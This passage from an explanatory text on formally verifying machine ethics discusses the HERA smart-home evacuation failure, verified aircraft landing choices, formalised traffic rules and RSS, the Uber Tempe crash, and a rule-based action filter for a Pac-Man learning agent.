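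Condition 4 forbids the evacuation regardless of the size of the numbers, even if safety were worth ten million units and the electricity a thousandth of a unit. A Juno agent does nothing when no action is permissible.

It is debatable whether the home followed the principle of double effect. The encyclopedia describes the principle in terms of morally grave harms, such as causing a death, and a few minutes of lighting is not one. HERA's conditions treat every negative number alike, so they are stricter than the principle they formalise. The program followed those conditions perfectly, but someone applying the principle itself would probably have turned on the lights.

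### Checking the other conditions, and the repair

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to evacuate to condition 4. Working through their printed model by hand shows that conditions 2 and 3 also fail, which they don't discuss. Condition 2 fails because the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on, and this consequence has a utility of −1. Condition 3 fails because the only intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the model gives this no utility. It gives safety a utility of +10 but doesn't list it as intended. On this reading, the home in the printed model wouldn't evacuate at noon either. The printed model is a simplification, so the full program may not have these two faults.

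The developers of Juno could not agree on how to fix the example. By 2024, Dennis and Fisher leaned towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of 0, and the −1 would move to a new item, "resources used", which doesn't help anyone to see.

The table below applies this repair to the option of turning on the lights and evacuating, with unlisted utilities set to 0 and the intentions of the two actions considered together. It uses the 2017 wording of the conditions because Dennis and Fisher's formulas for conditions 2 and 4 are slightly stricter. The difference in condition 2 is apparently accidental, since they write "greater than or equal to zero" when they state it in words.

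| Condition | Printed model | Cost moved to "resources used" | Safety also listed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad in itself | met | met | met |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | broken | met | met |
| 3. Something good intended | broken | broken | met |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | broken | met | met |
| 5. Positive total | met | met | met |

The repair to condition 4 also fixes condition 2, but the printed model needs a second change before the home will evacuate. Juno's Kantian reasoner already has a feature that could make this change. Its developers found that users had trouble listing the goals of every action, so they let users list the goals of the whole system, such as safety, and Juno works out which actions serve them.

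The repair has a more general weakness, because a programmer could use the same trick on the lie to Mr. Smith. The programmer would give his false belief a utility of 0 and add a further consequence, "Mr. Smith has been wronged", with a utility of −1. Being wronged doesn't motivate him to exercise, so condition 4 no longer applies, and the robot is allowed to lie. Moving the negative utility to a separate consequence is reasonable for electricity and seems like cheating for the lie, but HERA's conditions don't distinguish the two cases, so a person has to decide which harms belong to the means and which merely follow from it.

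Leaving the house raises the same problem as turning on the lights. *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides (Dennis, 2023), gives a fuller version of the model in which people leaving the house has a utility of −1. Leaving is a means to safety, so condition 4 would forbid evacuation even in daylight, and moving the negative utility of the lighting wouldn't help. The 2021 case study avoids this by setting the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire. In the slides, being able to see has a utility of +2 in some contexts, but with the original negative utility on the lights, the home could not turn on a lamp for somebody to read by.

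### Why approval by stakeholders is not enough

Developers of such systems often respond to moral disagreement by asking stakeholders, the people affected, what they value and how they rank those values. If the program represents the values explicitly, stakeholders can inspect and approve the list. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that a system built this way still needs to be verified and is not "correct by construction".

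Suppose the developers had shown the family each part of the model: lighting uses some electricity, which is slightly bad; people need to see to get out; and one shouldn't do something bad as a means to something good. A family might well accept all three without noticing that together they forbid an evacuation at night. Such a consequence would be even harder to notice in a model with hundreds of equations.

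Dennis and Fisher judge that many people would have missed the problem, particularly people without training in formal reasoning. They don't report a test of this, but their own experience supports it. They missed the problem themselves because they hadn't fully grasped the conditions. Bentzen and Lindner, two of the Juno developers who then failed to agree on a solution, had helped to write HERA.

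It would help if the developers investigated the family's values more thoroughly when asking for approval, but Dennis and Fisher point out that this isn't always possible. A home might learn its users' priorities after it has been installed, when nobody is around to run a workshop. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could recheck its own ethics against standard scenarios after each change, and alert someone if the new preferences give strange results.

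Another option is to ask stakeholders to approve decisions instead of principles. A family that overlooked condition 4 would still notice a decision not to evacuate them during a fire. Dennis and Fisher recommend something similar.

### Faithful to the theory, or right about the case

They distinguish two kinds of property that a model checker can examine. One kind concerns whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the option the theory ranks least bad. The three theorems about the Asimov-law robots are of this kind. The smart home would pass such a check, since it never took an action that its conditions forbade.

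The other kind of property concerns whether the developers chose the right rules. They describe a scenario, decide what the system ought to do in it, and check that it does. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it always evacuates in a fire, day or night and regardless of other background conditions. They compare the two kinds of property to verification and validation. The scenario check is also a formal proof, but it validates the ethical rules only because the developers decided what the system should do without consulting those rules.

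*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) had already suggested that systems whose reasoning is correct by design might still need checks of "sanity" properties. The 2021 Juno paper includes one such check, a proof that each of two agents, one utilitarian and one Kantian, eventually attempts to evacuate the house whenever it believes there is a fire. The paper reports no such proof for an agent that follows double effect.

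The wording of such a property also matters. This one requires only an attempt to evacuate, so a smart home that attempted an evacuation in the dark house but left the lights off would satisfy it, although nobody would get out. A safer property would require that people leave the house, but proving it needs extra assumptions, as does the stronger theorem about the earthquake robot.

### An aircraft looking for somewhere to land

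Dennis and Fisher illustrate scenario properties with an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave the aircraft's agent an ethical policy and verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. The policy has four principles, listed here from the worst to violate to the least bad:

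1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage yourself.
4. Do not damage property.

Of two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations of that kind. If the plans are still tied, it compares the next most serious kind, and so on. No amount of property damage can therefore outweigh harm to a person.

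In the landing scenario, the aircraft has up to four options. Landing in an empty field violates nothing. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with overhead power lines puts property at risk, and landing in a field with people in it puts people at risk. The team had the model checker try every combination of available options, at most 16 in all. It confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. A programmer could have confirmed this by running 16 tests. The model checker's advantage over testing grows with the number of options and of things that can change while the aircraft is choosing.

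The four principles don't distinguish the road from the field with power lines, since choosing either violates only the rule about property. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same team, uses a more detailed list. Under that list, both sites risk damage to critical infrastructure, but the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the aircraft chooses the road. Whether the agent can tell two sites apart therefore depends on how finely someone has divided the possible harms.

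The agent also considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so it treats a field with one person in it the same as a field with fifty. Checking that the aircraft avoids people whenever it can would not reveal this, but testing a scenario where those are the only two fields would.

The earlier paper also contains an example of how scenarios can reveal a wrong policy. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or continue straight towards an aircraft with people on board. In the text, hitting the other aircraft is the worst outcome and damaging itself is the least bad, so it turns left. The printed program reverses these ranks, so the agent would continue towards the occupied aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its policy would still succeed. This is probably only a misprint,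 because the team reports that the agent turned left, but checking which way the aircraft turns would immediately reveal such a mistake.

The team wrote the planners for each scenario by hand, with the violations already marked, so these checks would not reveal a planner that fails to detect a walker in the "empty" field.

### Whether formalisation exposed the fault or caused it

The smart home's failure can also count in favor of formal methods. If the developers had written their principles in prose, nobody would have had a reason to connect a small cost for electricity with a rule against bad means. Because the model was explicit, they could trace the refusal to a particular condition and number, discuss several repairs, and test each one. *Formal Raising* argues more generally that formal properties make the chosen ethics transparent and testable, although they cannot settle which ethics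 a society should choose or make up for a wrong world model. *Embedded ethics* similarly runs formal models of utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and double effect on dilemmas to bring out the issues at stake.

This defense is right that formalisation exposed the fault, but it omits that formalisation also helped to create it. A human caretaker with the same principles in prose would have switched on the lights without hesitation, because people don't regard an electricity bill as the kind of harm that double effect is about. The problem arose when someone defined "harm" as "any number below zero". It is still better to find such faults in a model than in a house, and any program that makes the decision needs a precise rule, whether or not anyone can read it.

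Scenario tests find errors only in the cases somebody thought to try. If the developers had listed safety as an intended consequence but kept the cost assigned to the lights, the home would have evacuated during a daytime fire and failed only at night. A tester who tried only a fire at noon would have missed the error, but a model checker would also have tried a fire at night.

But the verification can't test situations that depend on facts missing from the model. In the printed equations, people can see whenever the lights are on, so no scenario has thick smoke in the hallway. People are safe once they leave, so no scenario has the fire just outside the front door. The designers of the early-warning station in Greenland likewise failed to account for the moon. Experienced firefighters could probably name a dozen more such cases, which is a good reason to have them write the scenarios. The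 aircraft team took a similar approach, basing its scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

### Recent tools for checking ethical rules

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to find faults in ethical rules before anyone builds them into a machine. Many use SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true". One example is that when a care robot detects that its user has fallen, it must call for help within two minutes. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), the language has proved accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators.

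*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a program that checks whether a set of these rules contains conflicts or redundant rules, fails to prevent some undesirable behavior, or is too restrictive. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) combines this program with another method, which compares rules in pairs and tracks their timing, and applies both to an assistive robot. The paper recommends that developers conclude a compliant robot is infeasible if they can't find rules that fit the robot's capabilities.

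*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of a conflict that would be easy to miss. A system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient changes their consent to allow only partial tracking. The new consent forbids the current tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC identifies the two rules responsible. Developers can trace those rules to the values they came from, and must then decide which value takes priority.

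These tools would help with the smart home only if someone had already thought about fires. The home's conditions don't contradict each other, so a search for conflicts would find nothing. If the developers had added the rule "when there is a fire, evacuate", a tool could in principle have found the conflict between that rule and the existing conditions. Similarly, a check for excessive restriction would work only if somebody had stated that evacuation must remain possible.

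Stakeholders also have to understand the results. The 2025 debugging paper reports that people without technical training find the counterexamples from such checks hard to interpret, and it uses language models to help them. The aim is sensible, but a fluent but wrong explanation could lead someone to approve a rule they would otherwise have questioned.

### When people disagree about the right answer

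A scenario property states that the machine always gives the agreed answer in a scenario, so developers can write one only if people agree on the answer. Almost everyone agrees that a home should not leave people in a fire, so the developers could write that property with confidence. But Dennis and Fisher point out that for many trolley problems there is no general agreement on what is right, and that small changes in how a case is presented greatly affect people's judgments.

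Lindner and colleagues compared three ethical principles on the trolley, lying robot and sinking boat cases. In the boat case, the crew can save three people by throwing overboard the heaviest person, who would drown anyway if the boat sank. The third principle, named after the economist Pareto, permits an option unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

| Action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
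|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, killing one instead of five | required | permitted | optional |
| Throw the heaviest person overboard | required | permitted | required |
| Lie to Mr. Smith for his health | required | forbidden | optional |

The theories can disagree even about a quiet evening at home. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a mother who has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents and a child who would be quiet if the home turned on a video game, which is considered bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, since the mother will then watch her favorite show. The Kantian choice is to turn it on and remind her about the presents, so that the child benefits too. Under double effect, the home should do nothing. A team could prove that a home follows any one of these theories, but the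 home's behavior would depend on which theory the team chose.

Some of this disagreement is about facts or values that a machine could learn. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a robot doesn't know whether it is good to bake a cake or to kill three people. It starts with even odds on each, then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. Its confidence that killing is permissible falls to 20% under the utilitarian principle and double effect, and to 36% under the Pareto principle. With more such observations, it would approach zero under all three principles. More observations wouldn't settle the case of Mr. Smith, because the theories disagree there even when they use the same utilities.

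Lindner and colleagues treat such disagreement as useful information. If several principles permit a plan, more people are likely to accept it, and if they conflict, the robot can pause and ask a human. This seems reasonable for video games, but it would be less helpful for an aircraft that is running out of fuel, because there may not be time to wait for an answer.

Another approach is to compare the machine with experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The result depends on which ethicist the developers ask, since a utilitarian and a Kantian would pass different machines. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about stakeholders in the ethics statement of their 2021 paper, asking whose ethics such a system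 captures, who is left out of the consultation, and when society's values should override those of the people who live in the house.

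## Automated cars and formalised traffic rules

Unlike hospitals and smart homes, road traffic has a written code that everyone in a country already has to follow. A team that wants to prove a car behaves properly doesn't have to choose between ethical theories such as Kant's and utilitarianism, and experts who disagree about what a rule means can look up what the courts have decided. For these reasons, the fullest attempt to prove that a machine in a public place follows norms is based on traffic law.

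Legislators wrote traffic rules for people and left many of them vague. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, has rules about safe distance but doesn't clearly define how large that distance is. A human driver can manage without a precise definition, but a program needs a distance in metres.

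### From "endangered" to a formula

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) formalised part of the German traffic code on overtaking. The team, which included legal scholars as well as computer scientists, first wrote each rule in temporal logic, treating phrases such as "safe distance" as yes-or-no symbols. It then defined each symbol in terms of positions, speeds and braking.

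The passage contains three rules. Drivers who move to the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone behind them in that lane. They must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and they must not obstruct the road user they are overtaking.

Rizaldi and colleagues first had to settle what "endangered" means in law. Citing German court decisions, they conclude that an overtaking driver may cause a following car to slow down, as long as it can do so safely and without a collision. The first rule then requires that whenever the car is beginning to overtake, it keeps a safe distance from the cars behind it. A distance is safe if, when the car in front makes an emergency stop, the car behind can brake hard after its reaction time and not hit it. The team wrote a program that checks this condition and used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove the program sound and complete.

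They then tried the rules on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, driven by an existing controller for automated cars. The first and third rules held, but the second failed. Its formula requires the car to start merging back exactly when it is safe to return, and the controller waited longer.

A rough calculation suggests that the problem lay more in the formula than in the controller. The car starts at 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h) and overtakes one doing 11.1 (40 km/h). Both can brake at 8 m/s² and have a reaction time of 1 second. Because the faster car would need more road to stop, the definition counts a gap of only 1.4 metres as safe once that car is in front. If the overtaking car keeps its speed, it reaches that gap after about 4.5 seconds, and the formula requires it to start merging at that instant. The controller began merging after 7.3 seconds, when the car would have been about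 17 metres ahead, which most drivers would probably prefer.

Rizaldi and colleagues weakened the rule so that the car may merge only when it is safe, and the manoeuvre then passed. De Millo and colleagues had warned about changing a specification in light of the program it is meant to check. The weaker formula no longer expresses "as soon as possible", so a car that stayed in the left lane indefinitely would satisfy it. Rizaldi and colleagues mention another notation, signal temporal logic, that can include time limits. The rule could then require the car to merge within a few seconds of it becoming safe, but someone would have to choose the exact limit.

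### The distance to the car in front

Companies often try to show that an automated car is safe by driving it a great many miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that this can't work. Human driving in the United States leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours. The paper assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even in a test that long, a car twice as dangerous as the target would have about a 14% chance of finishing without a death. Any change to the planning software would also require repeating the test.

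This is a quantitative version of the argument that Bringsjord and colleagues made for hospital robots. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, don't propose to prove that a car will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The only way to avoid such situations would be not to drive.

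They propose instead that a car should never cause an accident. The law already has a concept for this, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets that duty through five rules:

1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
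3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind may still be accelerating and takes some time to respond, and then it brakes more gently than the first. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. Let t be the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b the least braking that the car behind applies afterwards, and B the hardest braking expected of the car in front. The minimum distance is:

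d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the acceleration is at most 2 m/s². The car behind brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². These values are invented but plausible. The formula gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

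The proof that the car behind never hits the one in front is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance shrinks to the minimum, the car brakes, and the formula guarantees that it has enough room. It keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument then applies the next time the distance reaches the minimum.

If rain reduces the braking of the car behind from 4 to 3 m/s², the third term grows to about 80.7 metres and the required distance to about 76.7 metres. A car that still follows at 56.5 metres is some 20 metres too close. If the driver in front makes an emergency stop, in the worst case the car behind hits the stationary car at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. This collision does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the car behind can brake at 4 m/s². Rain would probably affect the car in front as well. If its hardest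 braking falls from 8 to 6 m/s², the required distance is about 68 metres, and the car behind is still 12 metres too close.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads. The car then has to detect that the road is wet and estimate how much this reduces its grip.

The value of B presents a different problem, because the car behind can't know how hard the car in front can brake. A high value makes the assumption safer but spreads traffic out. If B is infinite, the last term disappears and the required distance rises to 81.5 metres, as if the car in front were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set such values. B would then be part of the norm as well as an assumption about other drivers, since it would determine which risks a careful driver may ignore.

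RSS is also designed to avoid conflicts like the one between the hotel robot's two duties. Each nearby car sets a limit on how much the automated car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

Other teams have since checked parts of RSS by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the model don't collide along the direction of the lane. It also derives Python code from the model for testing in simulation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It deliberately leaves out the equations of motion, so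 its conclusions don't depend on how a particular car moves, but they also can't give a distance in metres.

### A way out at every moment

A car can also check its own plans while it drives. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) present a safety layer that checks plans for what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic law.

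The layer sits between the car's ordinary planner and its controls, so it is an action filter. It works roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes a path.
2. The layer calculates every place that other road users could legally reach over the next few seconds, with an allowance for measurement errors.
3. It looks for a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that would keep the car clear of all those places after the first part of the path.
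4. If it finds one, the car starts along the path and keeps the fallback ready. If it doesn't, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

A car with this layer makes a move only if it will still have a safe option afterwards, which avoids the fault that stranded the rescue robot in a corner of the grid.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on scenarios recorded in real traffic. Other road users in a recording don't react to the car, which would be a serious weakness if the tests were the only evidence. The proof partly makes up for this because it covers every legal reaction. In 2021 Pek and Althoff also described experiments with a BMW 7 Series test car. They wrote that earlier methods of this kind were too slow for planners that revise their plans 20 times a second or more, and that many offered no alternative when a plan was unsafe.

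By 2025 there was a large body of research on formal traffic rules. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) surveys their use in specifying, monitoring and controlling automated driving, and attempts to infer rules by machine learning. The work covered in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) includes formal rules for highways and intersections, programs that monitor whether a car is driving legally, and language models that translate traffic rules into temporal logic. Automatic translation could save a lot of time, but the merging rule shows that a formula can translate the words fairly and still require odd driving.

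These surveys are evidence about research, but they don't establish that regulators have set the values in the distance formula or that a carmaker sells a vehicle with a machine-checked proof that it obeys traffic law. The BMW in those experiments was a test car. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard existed for safe decision-making by automated vehicles, and urged companies and regulators to agree on one early.

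### Where the symbol "pedestrian" comes from

The distance formula requires the speed of the car in front, so the system must first detect that car. On a real road, perception software does this by turning data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. Much of this software is machine-learned, and the rules are applied to its output.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives the classic account of this difficulty. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. A program that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but nothing inside the program connects those symbols to the world.

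Harnad thinks that those who say the program only needs to be connected to cameras and other devices greatly underestimate how hard it is to pick out the things that the symbols refer to. To call something a horse, a system has to find features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else that might be confused with them. This is hard because the images that different categories produce blend into one another. Harnad proposed that detectors should learn the distinguishing features from experience, and that neural networks were a natural candidate for the job. Names for what the detectors pick out would then serve as the elementary symbols.

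An automated car with learned perception and written rules resembles this hybrid. But learning the detectors doesn't make them provable. Rizaldi and colleagues could prove their distance checker correct because they had a mathematical definition of a collision to compare it with. Nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels or laser reflections. The network learns from examples that people have labelled, so there is no formal statement of what it should detect, and without one nobody can prove that it detects the right things. (Researchers can prove other things about networks, for instance that a small change to an image doesn't change the answer.)

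Part of the philosophical problem doesn't matter for a car. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) concludes that none of the proposed solutions, many of which combine symbols with neural networks, appears to explain how a symbol can really be about something without depending on human interpretation. A traffic proof can depend on human interpretation, since engineers and regulators know what a pedestrian is. It only needs the symbol to appear when a pedestrian is there. Engineers can test that, though far more can go wrong on a city street than in the laboratory arena where Jilk's objection arose for the NAO robots.

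### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator at the wheel. It carried no proof of compliance with traffic rules, so the crash isn't a counterexample to one. It is useful here because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how the software's symbols changed in the last seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

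| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
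| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually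 rather than brake as hard as possible. The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

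Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### What a proof over symbols could have found

A proof about the decision software would have taken the classifications as given, but it could still have covered what the software did with them. A team could have used a model checker to test every possible sequence of classifications against the property that the car slows down in time for any object it tracks continuously into its lane. The checker would have found a counterexample in which the object's classification changes at every step, so the object always appears stationary to the software. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its classification changes.

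Fixing this fault could have made a large difference. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits, or about 62 metres with the one-second delay.

A proof could also have covered the delay. In RSS, the delay would count as part of the response time. If the response time in the earlier example rises from 1 second to 2, the minimum distance rises from 56.5 to 91 metres. The decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable would also violate a simple property such as "if a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as its design allows".

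But this depends on somebody writing the properties independently of the design. Uber's engineers had chosen the delay on purpose, so a specification they wrote might have included it. If their formal model of the world had people crossing only at crosswalks, a proof would have succeeded without covering this crossing.

A proof would have relied on the assumption that the operator would take over in an emergency. She was looking down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, so the assumption was often false. A runtime monitor could have checked it using the camera inside the SUV, which was already recording her.

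Engineers can also choose symbols that are easier to ground. The software misclassified the object, but lidar had detected something from 5.2 seconds before impact. If the car had assumed that an unknown object might move like a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car, it would have depended much less on classifying the object correctly. However, it would also have braked for many harmless objects, and Uber had added its delay because of false alarms. As with the value of B, a more cautious assumption makes the theorem apply more often but makes the car less useful.

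### Error margins and redundant sensors

Defenders of formal traffic rules can allow for imperfect perception by assuming that its errors stay within certain limits and adding a margin. In the example with two cars on a dry road, suppose that the measured speed of the car in front may be wrong by up to 1 m/s and the measured distance by up to 1 metre. In the worst case the car in front is doing only 19 m/s, so the formula requires 58.9 metres, plus 1 metre for the error in distance. If the car behind keeps a measured distance of 59.9 metres, 3.4 metres more than before, the proof holds despite both errors.

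This works well for measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the perception software misses a car or reports a walking woman as a stationary object.

To guard against missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. They claim that this redundancy reduces the data needed to reach their target of one fatality in a billion hours to about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. If two systems fail independently and an accident requires both to fail in the same hour, the target allows each to fail about once in 30,000 hours, because 1/30,000 × 1/30,000 is roughly one in a billion. A company can measure a failure rate of that size.

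Multiplying the two risks is valid only if the systems fail independently. Adding risks, as was done for the hotel robot, doesn't require this, so that sum was valid even if one power cut disabled several parts. If some condition, such as heavy fog, blinds both systems once in a million hours, the risk is a thousand times higher than the target. Both systems may also have learned from examples with the same gaps, and so fail in the same situations.

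More sensors would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. The SUV had radar, lidar and cameras, and the driving software reported no sensor failures. The mistakes came when the software classified what the sensors had detected and predicted where it would go.

### Blameless cars that still crash

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that if we can prove that an automated vehicle always obeys the traffic rules, nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. Such a proof would show that the vehicle is blameless, which is a weaker claim than that no collision occurs. It would be useful when two automated cars collide and each manufacturer blames the other, since investigators could run a verified checker on the recorded data.

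If all road users followed RSS and its assumptions held, a proof that a car never causes an accident would also prove that it is never in one, because nobody would cause accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". In traffic that includes ordinary drivers, a car can be in many accidents without causing any. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. According to the NTSB, another vehicle struck Uber's in 33 of these, including 25 rear-end crashes. Under the usual rule that the driver behind is responsible, Uber's vehicles would be blameless in most or all of those 25. A passenger injured in such a crash might still want to know whether the test vehicle had braked in a way that no human driver would expect.

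The Tempe crash is a harder case because the NTSB found that the woman's crossing violated Arizona law. Legal safety, as Pek and colleagues define it, assumes that other road users act lawfully, so it would not have guaranteed that a car would avoid hitting her, although a car with their safety layer might have braked anyway. RSS is stricter because its fifth rule requires a car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So whether a car could have killed this woman and still had a valid proof of blamelessness depends on whether its rules included a duty like the fifth one.

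A court might not accept a proof of compliance, because the formulas are one interpretation of the law and judges can adopt another. According to the legal analysis by Rizaldi and colleagues, German law sets no fixed following distance. The following car must be able to stop behind the one in front if that one brakes unexpectedly, and the distance this takes depends on both cars' speeds and the road surface. A car following at 56.5 metres in the rain could comply with a formula calibrated for dry roads, and a German court could still find that it was too close.

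## A trained game player whose actions are checked against norms

Engineers wrote the rules that Uber's driving software followed, so somebody could in principle have checked them. A program that has learned how to act by trial and error contains no such rules. A common proposal is to leave the learned part alone and prove something about a filter on its actions.

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes such a filter for a program that plays Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating food pellets while a blue ghost and an orange ghost move at random. A ghost that catches the player ends the game. If the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The norm forbids eating ghosts. A filter failure harms no one, and the team can run a thousand games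 and count the violations.

The player learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its estimates of how much reward each will bring. The result is a policy, which selects an action for every state of the game. The team trained a "hungry" policy that chases scared ghosts and a "safe" one that avoids all ghosts because its training didn't distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones.

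### One decision, step by step

Suppose the player is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north. The filter, which Neufeld and colleagues call a normative supervisor, works like this:

1. A labeling function turns the state of the game into yes-or-no propositions: the player is at (2,3), a ghost is at (2,5), and the ghost is scared.
2. The supervisor adds rules for this position. According to one of them, the ghost is "in north range", because it is within one square of (2,4), where a move north would take the player.
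3. The norm forbids eating ghosts. Another rule makes a move north count as eating: if a scared ghost is in north range and eating it is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden.
4. A theorem prover, SPINdle, derives the prohibition on moving north. It derives none for the other moves.
5. The supervisor passes the remaining moves to the policy, which picks the one with the highest expected reward.

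The ghost might not move to (2,4), but the supervisor treats any move that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation.

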